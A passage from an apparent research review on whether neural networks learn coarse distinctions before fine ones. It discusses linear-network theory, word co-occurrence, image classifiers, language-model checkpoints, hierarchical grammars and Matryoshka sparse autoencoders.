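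Saxe and colleagues went beyond a hand-made example by generating data with a process like evolution. Each property passes down a tree of items and has a small chance of changing on each branch, so items with a recent common ancestor end up similar. They calculated the modes for this process and found that broader distinctions always had larger singular values. They also compared the theory with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items from one another.

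The coarse-to-fine order described above unfolds over the course of training. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same animals and plants to study a different order, which is how the items separate from the first layer to the last once training is over.

### From lists of properties to text

A similar argument may apply to language models, although they learn to predict the next token instead of learning from lists of properties. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) consider a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. Each entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average. In a simplified model where every word and context has its own freely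 adjustable vector, the time to learn a mode of this table is again inversely proportional to the mode's strength.

They also trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on sentences like "The organism that grows roots is...". It had separated animals from plants by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data). Finer classes, such as things that live in water, emerged between epochs 40 and 200. The proof uses squared error, but language models train on a different loss, cross-entropy, for which this order has been observed in experiments but not proved.

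Neither account explains why ordinary text would have coarse modes that are stronger than fine ones. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace this to which words appear near each other. They use WordNet, a database that links each concept to more general ones, as owl to bird and bird to animal. For words *i* and *j*, they measure co-occurrence as

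*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

where *P*ᵢⱼ is how often the two words appear near each other and *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ is how often they would by chance. The result is positive for words that appear together more than chance predicts. Because it compares the two rates, a pair of rare words can score as high as a pair of common ones.

On English Wikipedia, the average *M* falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. For example, "tree" and "plant", one step apart, co-occur more than "tree" and "organism", two steps apart. The decline also holds among pairs whose nearest common ancestor is at the same depth, so sharing a more specific ancestor doesn't fully explain it.

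The theorem assumes a perfectly symmetric tree in which *M* is positive, depends only on the distance between words, and falls as that distance grows. Each eigenvector of *M* can then be chosen either to give the same value to all words at a given depth or to contrast the subtrees below a single node. For example, if a pattern is positive on "bird" and negative on "fish", their contributions cancel at every other word, because that word is equally far from both. Multiplying by *M* therefore gives back the same contrast.

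The order of the eigenvalues follows from how these contrasts nest. The matrix for contrasts at the top of a shorter subtree is the upper-left corner of the matrix for a taller one. Adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix, while keeping it symmetric, never lowers its largest eigenvalue, so the leading contrast at a higher node has an eigenvalue at least as large as that at a lower node.

Nava and Wyart fit the decline with 1.967*e*^(−1.235*d*), where *d* is the number of steps. For the seven words of the organism tree, this gives an eigenvalue of about 3.5 for the mode that all seven share, 2.7 for animals versus plants, and 1.8 for each of the finer splits. The coarse-to-fine ordering covers only the leading contrast at each node. A weaker animal–plant mode, with an eigenvalue of about 1.2, comes after the bird–fish split.

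Word2vec learns one vector per word from co-occurrence. If the vectors have *d* dimensions, it approximately keeps the top *d* eigenvectors of *M*, so a smaller embedding leaves out the finer modes. With two dimensions, the seven vectors would separate animals from plants but put "bird" and "fish" in the same place. It would take four dimensions to also separate birds from fish and trees from flowers.

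Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on symmetric WordNet trees of 15 words, with up to 5,000 trees for each root word. They compared the leading eigenvectors predicted by the theory with those of the word vectors. For many different roots, the match was much closer than for shuffled words. The result also held for Gemma 2B, a Google language model, where they tested the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token.

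These tests support the theory's geometry but provide no evidence about timing, because Gemma was already trained and the vectors described as word2vec came directly from the eigenvectors of *M*, without a training run. The study also left out words that were ambiguous within its vocabulary and gave each concept a single parent, even where WordNet lists several.

The earlier toy examples treated "animal" and "bird" as perpendicular directions. In Gemma, the difference between a child concept's vector and its parent's is nearly perpendicular to the parent's vector. Nava and Wyart found the same approximate relationship in vectors built purely from their fitted co-occurrence curve. This suggests that a model can end up with a hierarchical geometry without any special mechanism for hierarchies.

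### Does word2vec learn the modes one after another?

It does, to a good approximation. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the word2vec loss with a simpler one that is nearly the same when the vectors are small. With suitable weights on the word pairs, training then amounts to finding word vectors *W* that minimize

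‖*WW*ᵀ − *M*‖²

This is the same *M* that Nava and Wyart use. When the vectors start very small, each mode follows the S-shaped curve from Saxe's theory, over a time of roughly one divided by its eigenvalue. The vectors spread out first along one direction, then along a second, and the loss falls in steps. By this rule, a model trained only on the seven organism words would learn the animal–plant split in about two-thirds of the time it needs for the bird–fish split.

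Karkada and colleagues checked the theory on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, using a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200-dimensional embeddings. The simplified model closely matched real word2vec in its learning curves and learned directions. It completed 65.1% of a standard set of analogies (such as man is to woman as king is to queen), compared with 68.0% for word2vec. In real word2vec, the modes mix slightly as they develop. Clean separation depends on weights that reduce the influence of very frequent word pairs, and word2vec's usual settings only approximate those weights.

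The strongest modes on Wikipedia corresponded to topics rather than levels of a taxonomy. The first was biography (with names like Scott and Frank), the second government, and the third geography. By the hundredth mode, the closest words had no obvious theme. This limits how far the two studies can be combined. Nava and Wyart show that coarse splits are stronger when you look at 15 related words by themselves. In the full vocabulary, the contrast between animals and plants competes with every other topic and may be spread over many modes, each learned at a different time.

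Karkada and colleagues studied contrasts such as "man" versus "woman" and found that a few strong modes carried most of the information about each one. As training added more modes, each contrast first became clearer and then noisier, because many later modes had little to do with it.

In their model, comparing finished word vectors of different dimensions is mathematically equivalent to following one large model through training. A model with 50 dimensions ends where a larger one would be after learning its first 50 modes, so increasing the dimension adds modes in the same order as training does. This result is about the dimension of the model that learns the words. It doesn't apply to the number of latents in an SAE, where larger dictionaries can lose general latents that smaller ones had.

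### When a coarse distinction comes late

The theory really predicts that strong modes come first. Whether these are also the coarse ones depends on the data.

In the four-item example, *A* is an item's overlap with itself, *B* is its overlap with its sibling, and *C* is its overlap with an item in the other branch. The eigenvalue is *A* + *B* − 2*C* for the branch split and *A* − *B* for the finer splits, so the branch split is stronger exactly when *B* > *C*, meaning that siblings have more in common than items from different branches. If the properties were mostly about where things live, a bird might share more with a tree than with a fish. The network would then first learn a division we wouldn't call coarse in biology, because the order depends on the hierarchy in the training data.

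People often learn names at a middle level first, such as "bird" before "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues give a similar explanation for this well-known finding. If middle-level categories differ so sharply that their similarity is negative, their modes become the strongest and the network learns them first.

A large category can also be weak because its members share too little. For separate categories hidden in noise, Saxe and colleagues derive a measure they call coherence:

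coherence = SNR × (items in category × shared properties) / √(all items × all properties)

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how much more likely a property is inside the category than outside it. The network fails to learn a category whose coherence is 1 or less. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items that share 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. A category of 200 items that share only 5 properties has a coherence of 0.79, so the network misses it. Saxe and colleagues contrast dogs, which have many properties in common, with blue things, which don't.

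Rarity also delays learning. Suppose the data also include four minerals that form the same kind of tree, share no properties with the organisms, and each appear a hundredth as often as each organism. The network learns the two groups independently, and it learns the minerals according to the same equations but 100 times more slowly. The main division among minerals is half learned at about 215τ, long after the network has learned to tell birds from fish at 3.5τ.

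In a test by Zhao and Thrampoulidis, two classes appeared in many contexts and two appeared in only one each. The model had begun to separate the common classes by step 13 but was still confusing the rare ones at step 30. All four classes were at the same level of the hierarchy, so the difference in timing came from how much of the data each one covered.

It is also unclear how much of this applies to large nonlinear networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists as an open problem which statistics of natural data a model learns from and whether they change during training. If they do, a fixed list of modes could predict early training well and later training badly.

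### Frequency and smoothness

There are other reasons why a network might learn coarse distinctions first, and they don't always predict the same order.

The simplest explanation is that a network gets more practice on common features. Within one branch of a tree, this puts "animal" before "bird", just as mode strength does. But frequency and mode strength can predict different orders. The category of blue things, with 200 members, is five times as common as the one with 40, so frequency alone would put it first, yet the network fails to learn it. Nava and Wyart's measure of co-occurrence also adjusts for how common each word is, so the coarse modes they find can't simply be due to general words being more frequent.

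Another explanation is spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn low-frequency functions before high-frequency ones. Frequency here means how quickly the function changes between nearby inputs, not how often a feature occurs. Simplicity bias is the broader idea that networks learn simple rules before complicated ones. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) cites earlier work on both.

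Even in a network with one layer of weights, the inputs alone can determine what is learned first. If the inputs are correlated, the error along an input direction with variance *v* shrinks in proportion to *e*^(−*vt*/τ). A direction with variance 4 is half learned at about 0.17τ, and one with variance 1 at about 0.7τ. In very wide networks that behave almost linearly during training, the eigenvalues of a matrix called a kernel set the learning speeds in the same way. The kernel measures how similarly the network treats any two inputs. Smooth functions tend to have the largest eigenvalues, so they are usually learned first. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that such analyses describe networks whose features change slowly and may not explain how features are learned.

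Spectral bias and Saxe's theory make different predictions when a coarse category doesn't match how things look. In photographs, dolphins look more like tuna than like cats. A function that separates mammals from fish must therefore change quickly between similar images, so spectral bias predicts that the network learns it late. Saxe's theory assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, so a dolphin looks no more like a tuna than like a cat. Under that assumption, the order of learning depends only on what the network has to predict, and the network could learn to separate mammals from fish early if mammals share many properties.

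### Why an SAE need not learn in the same order

An SAE trained on a network's activations may not learn coarse distinctions first, even if the network does, because latents differ from modes. The animal–plant mode is positive for animals and negative for plants, so it is active on every item in the example. An SAE latent can't be negative and should be inactive on most inputs, so the SAE would need separate latents for "animal" and "plant". Modes of equal strength also aren't unique. For example, the bird–fish and tree–flower modes can be mixed in any proportion and describe the data equally well.

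On real text, the modes are also harder to interpret than SAE latents usually are. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that single modes of simplified story and encyclopedia text mostly had no clear meaning. Recognizable groups such as past-tense verbs appeared only when the researchers combined the signs of five to seven modes. A feature like "past-tense verb" therefore doesn't correspond to a single mode with a single learning time.

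The order is also harder to see in the activations of a finished network than in those from the middle of training. In the four-item example, when the animal–plant mode is half learned, the squared distance between the bird and the tree is about seven times that between the bird and the fish. By the end of training, it is only 1.4 times as large.

The linear theory doesn't establish that an SAE will also learn coarse directions first, even though coarse modes keep somewhat more variance in the finished network and an SAE, too, has two layers of weights (the encoder and the decoder). The S-shaped curves depend on both layers starting near zero, but the decoder directions of a typical SAE have length one from the start. The theory also leaves out the SAE's ReLU and sparsity constraint. As the "robin" example showed, the sparsity constraint can favor a dictionary with no "animal" latent, however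 early the network learned that concept.

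## Do real networks learn in that order?

Image classifiers learn coarse distinctions first, separating animals from artifacts long before they can tell most individual classes apart. The evidence from language models is mixed. Their predictions start to separate classes of words at least as early as single words, but the latents that researchers find inside them tend to go from narrow to general. When data come from nested rules, like those of a grammar, networks learn small local patterns first and large structures last.

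Much of the disagreement comes from the word "coarse". It can mean a broad class of outputs, an abstract feature inside the network, or a long stretch of the input, and a network can learn these in different orders.

### Animals and artifacts before single classes

Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, followed image classifiers through training on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes such as "tabby cat". The only training labels were these specific classes. The researchers used WordNet to group the classes into artifacts (522 classes), animals (398) and others (80). They counted a prediction as correct at the coarse level if the predicted class was in the right group, so mistaking a bulldog for a spitz still counted as correct at that level.

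Coarse accuracy would look good early in training even if the network had learned nothing about animals, because the groups are easy to guess. Picking one of the 1,000 classes at random gives the right class 0.1% of the time and the right group about 44% of the time (0.522² + 0.398² + 0.080²). As a control, the researchers used three groups of the same sizes filled with random classes, so one group might contain a cat, a teapot and a truck. Guessing helps equally with both groupings, so any difference in accuracy must come from which classes are grouped together.

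The difference was large. ResNet-50, a standard image network, reached 95% of its best accuracy on the WordNet groups after 6 epochs, but needed 64 epochs on the random groups. A network can put an image in the right random group only by recognizing its class or by luck. If it gets a fraction *a* of the classes right and its mistakes fall at random, its accuracy on the random groups is

*a* + 0.44(1 − *a*)

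ResNet-50 finished with *a* = 0.79, which gives 88%, close to the measured 87.6%. Reaching 95% of that level takes *a* ≈ 0.71, or about 90% of the final accuracy on single classes. So the 64 epochs roughly mark when the network learned the individual classes, and the 6 epochs mark when it learned to separate animals from artifacts. At the end of training, 89% of the network's mistakes were within the right WordNet group.

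Three other networks, including a vision transformer, showed the same pattern. When the researchers used lower levels of WordNet, which have more and smaller groups, accuracy took longer to converge, as expected if networks learn gradually from coarse to fine. The effect also appeared on a smaller image dataset and on a text classification task. The text result is weaker evidence about learning order because that network had already trained on a lot of other text.

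The network didn't fully learn the coarse distinction early, though, and its accuracy on the WordNet groups kept rising slowly until the end of training. A smaller network, ResNet-18, made 61% more mistakes than ResNet-50 on the groups but only 44% more on the individual classes, so some animals and artifacts are evidently hard to tell apart.

These results support the order that the linear theory predicts, but not the theory's explanation for it. In that theory, coarse modes are stronger because birds and fish share properties that the network has to predict. ImageNet labels have no shared properties, since "tabby cat" is just as different from "spitz" as it is from "truck". With targets like these and uncorrelated inputs, every mode would be equally strong, so the network would learn them in no particular order. The early split must come from the photographs, presumably because animals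 look more like each other than like artifacts.

Malashin and colleagues tested two more specific explanations: that the coarse groups need only the blurry, low-detail part of an image, and that they need only the network's early layers, which settle sooner. Both explanations failed, and later layers were always better at distinguishing both the groups and the classes. Spectral bias in the broader sense remains possible, because a function can change slowly between similar images while still depending on their fine detail.

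### The hierarchy can fade again

For each pair of classes, the same researchers compared the number of steps between them in WordNet with the distance between the network's activations for those classes. The correlation rose quickly in the first 5 epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the top layers midway through training, and then declined.

The decline fits a known effect, neural collapse. If a classifier keeps training after it labels every training image correctly, the last-layer activations for each class converge toward a single point. These points move apart until they are all equally far from each other. In the earlier example, the bird would end up as far from the fish as from the tree. This layout suits unrelated labels, but it no longer shows which classes are related.

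An SAE trained on such activations would gain little from learning an "animal" latent, even though the distinction between animals and artifacts was among the first things the network learned.

Language models probably don't reach neural collapse. It appears only when accuracy on the training data reaches 100%, and the next word of a text is usually too uncertain to predict that accurately. Nava and Wyart still found a hierarchical layout in the fully trained Gemma 2B.

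### Verb classes and single verbs

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, ran a similar comparison on a language model, GPT-2 small, using 450 checkpoints saved over 400,000 training steps. They made use of the different kinds of nouns that follow different verbs. After "gave it to the", the next word is probably a person or an organization, and after "walked to the", it is probably a place. A network that learns coarse distinctions first should learn what verbs of giving have in common before it learns how "sell" differs from "grant".

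They compared 35 verbs of giving with 36 verbs of motion, all of which take "to". They also compared 16 verbs like "speak" and "meet" with 16 like "spray" and "load", all of which take "with". The preposition is the same within each comparison, so it can't explain any difference. For each verb, they took natural sentences, cut them off just before the noun, and averaged the model's next-token predictions. They then scored how much these averages differed between each pair of verbs, with zero meaning identical.

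If the score between verbs in the same class rises, the model has learned something about individual verbs. To detect learning about classes, they tested statistically whether a verb's predictions were closer to those of its own class than to those of the other.

For giving and motion, class differences appeared 50 steps before differences between single verbs, while for the other two classes both appeared at the same time. This pattern held in three training runs. The difference between giving and motion peaked around step 3,000, and the difference between the other two classes peaked around step 1,000. Verbs within a class kept diverging until the end of training.

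A lead of 50 steps is small and may partly reflect the measures used, since a statistical test over many verbs can detect a slight but consistent difference before an average visibly rises. The stronger evidence is that single verbs never came first and took much longer to finish.

Any learner might show this order on the same text. To check, Jian and Manning built a baseline that predicts only from counts of how often other words occur near each verb, in the kind of text GPT-2 trained on. Giving the baseline more text simulates more training. With little text, the verbs of giving all looked different, because each had its own accidental set of neighbors. GPT-2 never went through this stage. As the baseline read more, its verbs of giving became more alike, and they separated from the motion verbs only after that. However, the baseline cannot share evidence between verbs, so the comparison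 rules out pure memorization but not other simple methods that pool similar verbs.

Two tests of grammar gave similar results. One used relative clauses such as "the person that they spoke with", where the noun that normally follows the preposition is missing. As soon as predictions changed for single verbs, they changed in the same way across the verb class. But GPT-2 learned relative clauses around step 950 for verbs like "speak" and around step 1,900 for verbs of giving, whereas a strictly coarse-to-fine learner would have learned one rule for all verbs first and then adjusted it. GPT-2's order is more like learning "bird" and "fish" at different times without learning "animal" first. The order could also reflect how often each construction occurs, which the study didn't control for.

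### When outputs lag behind activations

A language model computes its predictions using its unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its row with the model's last activation. The rows are also learned, so predictions can change because the activations changed or because the rows did.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't yet use to choose the right word. The study used Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints. At step 512 of 143,000, a linear classifier could tell almost perfectly from the last activation of Pythia-6.9B whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. But the model itself did no better than chance at choosing between verb forms like "is" and "are".

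The length of this delay depends partly on the learning rate of the unembedding, which is an arbitrary training setting. In small models with 31 million parameters, lowering only that rate made the gap between activations and predictions last longer, while the final loss stayed almost the same.

This complicates the verb study, which uses GPT-2's predictions early in training to judge when it learned each distinction. The activations may have carried information about single verbs before the predictions did. The results show that differences between single verbs didn't appear in GPT-2's predictions before differences between classes, but they don't show which GPT-2 represented first.

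He and colleagues also looked in the unembedding itself for 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals. For each category, they trained a linear classifier on two-thirds of the rows to recognize its members and tested it on the rest. In Pythia-160M, the median accuracy rose from chance (50%) to 87% by the end of training. For 33 of the 35 categories, the largest gain came between steps 128 and 1,000, and all 35 were detectable by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

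By step 1,000, every category did better than nearly all the random control sets of tokens matched for frequency, length and similar properties, so the classifiers probably weren't just detecting common or short words. In Pythia-1B, the categories appeared over a slightly wider range of steps, from 128 to 2,000.

So a language model's unembedding picks up broad categories very early. This alone isn't evidence of a coarse-to-fine order, because the study didn't test finer categories like "bird", which might have appeared in the same interval as "animal".

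### Latents that go from narrow to general

To see features develop inside a model, researchers need to follow a latent from one checkpoint to the next. Separate SAEs make this hard because each learns its own list of latents. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the activations of several checkpoints at once. Each latent *i* has a single strength for all of them, but a separate direction for each checkpoint *t*:

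*f*ᵢ = ReLU(Σₜ *w*ᵢᵗ · *x*ᵗ + *c*ᵢ)

*x̂*ᵗ = *b*ᵗ + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢᵗ

The sparsity penalty grows with the length of the directions, so a direction shrinks toward zero at checkpoints where the latent isn't useful. The direction's length across checkpoints shows when the feature appears and fades.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the middle layers of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three open models with about a billion parameters each. They focused on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much worse the model would do without each latent, then described the most important ones by hand.

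The Pythia comparison used checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. Some latents that mattered early detected pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans" or "-ists" in "elitists". By 4 billion tokens, there was a latent for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Latents for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", became important later still.

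Early in BLOOM's training, latents often worked in only one language. A latent for the main verb of a sentence, for example, fired only on English. By the end of training, more of the important latents were shared between languages, especially languages written in the Latin alphabet.

"Plural nouns for people" is roughly a parent of "words ending in -ists", so this order looks like fine to coarse. But there are a few reasons to doubt that the model learned the specific features first.

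A language model doesn't have to learn to tell tokens apart, because each token enters the model as a different vector. A latent for a single token can therefore exist without any training. The linear theory also starts with distinct items, and training changes which of them the network treats alike.

Another is that a crosscoder is a sparse dictionary, and sparse dictionaries often lack latents for general features that the network has. The subject–verb results from He and colleagues suggest that this happened here. Their classifier could distinguish singular from plural subjects at step 512, close to the checkpoint where Bayazit and colleagues found latents for pieces of words. It was tested on nouns that weren't in its training data, so it couldn't have relied on a list of specific words. The result was clearest for Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B also represented whether the subject was singular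 or plural before its predictions reflected it. The two studies looked at different layers, so this isn't conclusive, but the model probably had a general direction for "plural" while the crosscoder's most important latents still looked specific.

The choice of checkpoints also affects the result. When He and colleagues applied a similar method to Pythia-1B's unembedding, 24% of the latents peaked early and then faded. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. Bayazit and colleagues note that early latents are hard to interpret, and their examples come from a single type of task.

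*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracked latents across 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some latents existed from the start, including most of those in the first two layers of Pythia-160M. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Around the same time, the directions of most latents turned sharply, ending up almost perpendicular to where they had been. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also used SAEs on checkpoints and found clear points in training at which features for categories emerge.

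To see what determines the order after that, Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 latents. A rating of 1 meant a single word, 2 meant synonyms or words of one class, 3 included whole categories, and 5 meant varied contexts with a common theme. Latents rated more complex tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Because higher ratings often meant more general latents, the correlation is weak evidence for a narrow-to-general order.

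Other results from the same study look more like a coarse-to-fine order. The loss falls quickly before most latents have formed, while the model learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. This resembles the linear network, which starts by giving every item the same average output. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token then appear between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Most latents that detect a repeated sequence appear between steps 10,000 and 100,000, perhaps because they depend on information from further back.

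### Small patterns before large ones

Sentences contain phrases, and phrases contain words. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the random hierarchy model to study learning on artificial data with this kind of nesting. The model works like a grammar with random rules. In a small version, one hidden symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of these expands into two more, and a third round gives a sequence of eight tokens. Every symbol has *m* interchangeable expansions, like different phrases with the same meaning, and no two symbols share an expansion.

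In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) trained networks to predict the last token of such a sequence from the ones before it. The last token correlates most strongly with its partner, because both come from the same expansion, and more weakly with more distant tokens, because more random choices separate them.

A correlation is useful only if it stands out from chance. If each level has *v* possible symbols, *P* training sequences produce chance correlations of about 1/√(*v*²*P*). For the true correlation at level *ℓ* to exceed this, the network needs about

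*P* = *v* *m*^(2*ℓ*−1) / (1 − *m*/*v*)

training sequences when symbols expand into pairs. Each further level takes *m*² times as much data. With 32 symbols and 8 expansions each, the theory gives these values:

| Levels learned | Previous tokens used | Training sequences needed | Average candidates for the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | 340 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 22,000 | 3.1 |
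| 3 | 7 | 1.4 million | 1.7 |

As the training set grew, the test loss of small transformers fell in steps at roughly these sizes. The grammar can produce about 67 million different sequences (32 × 8⁷), and the networks learned the hidden symbols without training on most of them. In a related test with convolutional networks, swapping one expansion at a given level for an interchangeable one stopped affecting the deeper layers once the training set was large enough for that level.

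This order comes from comparing separately trained networks given different amounts of data, so it could differ from the order within one training run. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) checked this in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* by tracking transformers during training on similar data, with sequences of 16 tokens. They compared the transformers' predictions with those of exact algorithms that accounted for only some levels of the hierarchy. The transformers first matched the algorithms that used only nearby tokens, then those that used longer and longer ranges.

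In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) found the same order in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The order appeared both as the dataset grew and over a single training run with new data at every step. Each further level multiplied the data needed by *m*, instead of *m²*. Their calculation assumes that the network finds the next level using the hidden symbols it has already identified, so learning the small patterns makes the larger ones easier to learn.

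Networks trained on real data learn in a similar order. After 100 million training tokens, a text diffusion model produced strings of unrelated words. After 1 billion, neighboring words fit together but the sentences didn't make sense, and after 10 billion the text stayed coherent for longer. An image model trained on ImageNet went from textures to parts of objects to whole scenes. Cagnetta and Wyart found that for Shakespeare's plays, ten times as much text lets a network use a context only about 2.3 times as long.

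The theory behind these results is incomplete. The random hierarchy model has a fixed tree and equally likely rules, which real language does not, and no one has proved that gradient descent on a deep network must follow this path. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) extends the approach to another class of grammars and confirms its predictions about data requirements in several types of network. But its theory also describes a proposed algorithm rather than gradient descent.

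### Do these results conflict?

On ImageNet, classifiers learned broad categories first, while an image generator learned small textures first. These findings are compatible because a small pattern can appear in many categories. A patch of fur covers only a few pixels, but many animals have it. A classifier could use fur early in training to recognize that an image shows an animal, and still need the overall shape to identify the species.

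The order also depends on what the network has to predict. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also trained transformers to predict the symbol at the top of the tree. In the first epochs, these networks learned how single tokens relate to the top symbol, along with correlations between nearby tokens. So a network can start learning about the largest structure right away if that structure is its label, though it needs the levels in between to predict the label fully correctly.

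In next-token prediction, learning small patterns first can even be a form of coarse-to-fine learning. A network that uses only the previous token groups together all contexts that end in the same token. When it starts to use three tokens, it splits each group into smaller ones. In the table above, the network's prediction narrows from 32 candidates to fewer than two as it goes from short patterns to long ones.

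The levels of a grammar also differ from those of a feature dictionary, where a parent is a more general category than its child, as "animal" is more general than "bird". A sentence contains a noun phrase but isn't a more general kind of noun phrase, so the late appearance of high-level symbols is little evidence that networks learn "animal" after "bird".

The evidence still conflicts on abstract features inside language models. Latents seem to go from narrow to general, but linear classifiers find general information very early. None of these language-model studies uses the same method to date when a parent feature and its child appear inside the network. One could do this by extending the unembedding tests to finer WordNet categories. But a classifier for "bird" would have fewer words to learn from than one for "animal", and might succeed later for that reason alone. The test would need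 a control with categories of equal size, like the one for ImageNet.

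## Can one dictionary learn coarse and fine features at the same time?

One dictionary can largely learn coarse and fine features at the same time. Because of a change to the loss, a Matryoshka SAE has specific latents and also keeps general ones that an ordinary SAE of the same size loses. All the latents still train together from the start, so the hierarchy lies only in their order in the dictionary.

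The remedy is incomplete because the first latents still show some of the mixing found in small dictionaries, and readers can't tell from the order which specific latent belongs under which general one.

### Nested prefixes

The method is named after Russian nesting dolls and adapts Matryoshka representation learning, which trains a list of numbers so that the first few are useful without the rest. To apply it to an SAE, Bussmann and colleagues choose a series of sizes, such as 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. For each size *m*, the first *m* latents form a prefix, so each prefix contains all the shorter ones.

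One training step then works like this:

1. The encoder computes the strengths of all 65,536 latents, and BatchTopK keeps the strongest across the batch, as in an ordinary SAE.
2. The decoder adds up the contributions of the first 2,048 latents, which gives a first reconstruction and its squared error.
3. The decoder adds the contributions of the next 4,096 latents, which gives a second reconstruction and a second error. It continues until it has used the whole dictionary.
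4. The five errors together form the loss, and one gradient step updates every latent.

Written out, the loss is

Σₘ ‖*x* − *b* − Σᵢ≤ₘ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ‖² + α*L*ₐᵤₓ

The outer sum runs over the chosen sizes, and *L*ₐᵤₓ is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents. A latent near the front of the list affects all five errors, while one near the end affects only the last.

This makes absorption expensive. If the "animal" latent stays off for birds, a prefix that leaves out the later "bird" latent has nothing to reconstruct a bird with. Take the earlier example, in which 40% of animal inputs also have "bird", 40% have "fish" and 20% have neither, and use two prefixes of one and three latents. The average squared errors on animal inputs are:

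| Code | First latent alone | All three latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents, "animal" first | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Absorbed, "animal and bird" first | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Absorbed, "animal but neither" first | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the errors in the middle column, which are equal for the codes with and without absorption, so the sparsity penalty favors absorption. The nested loss favors the codes without absorption. A strong enough sparsity penalty could still favor absorption, since the absorbed codes are sparser.

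Researchers can keep the sizes fixed throughout training or draw new ones at random for each batch. With fixed sizes, nothing stops a latent from absorbing part of another one in the same group, because the two always appear together. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, suggest that random sizes may prevent this. In their comparison on SAEs with about 16,000 latents, random sizes did about as well as fixed ones on most measures and slightly worse on two, so they used fixed sizes for their main experiment. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that random sizes helped. They drew the sizes from a different distribution and compared them with only three fixed sizes, so the two results don't directly conflict.

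Nested training with five prefixes takes about 50% longer than ordinary training. If computation is proportional to the number of latents, training five separate SAEs of these sizes would take about 81% more computation than training the largest alone. Nesting therefore offers only a modest saving over separate SAEs, and the main reason to use it is the quality of the latents.

The front latents may also settle earlier in training, since they receive a signal from all five errors. Bussmann and colleagues evaluated finished SAEs, so their results can't show whether this happens.

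### Why some mixing remains

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a known tree of 20 features, each with its own direction. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. The ordinary SAE showed absorption. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents stayed on when their children appeared, and each latent's direction closely matched one true feature and overlapped slightly with others.

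Those overlaps are what the loss favors. In the animal example, suppose the first latent points along (1, *a*, *a*), where *a* is the share of "bird" and "fish" mixed into "animal". The one-latent prefix does best at *a* ≈ 0.43, which is the hedging result from before. The full dictionary does best at *a* = 0, because on an animal that is neither a bird nor a fish, no other latent can remove the unwanted part. If the bird and fish latents fire only on their own inputs, the two errors on an average animal input add up to

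1.6 − 0.8(1 + 2*a*) / (1 + 2*a*²)

This is lowest, at 0.51, when *a* ≈ 0.37. A pure "animal" latent gives 0.8. The longer prefix therefore reduces the mixing only slightly. The bird latent also has to cancel the "fish" that the animal latent adds, so it points partly away from "fish" (cosine similarity about −0.54). Real overlaps should usually be smaller, since few features have children this common.

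The balance depends on the weight of the longer prefixes. If the three latents appear in four longer prefixes instead of one, *a* falls to 0.25. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues similarly adjust a Matryoshka SAE to balance hedging against absorption, but some of both remains.

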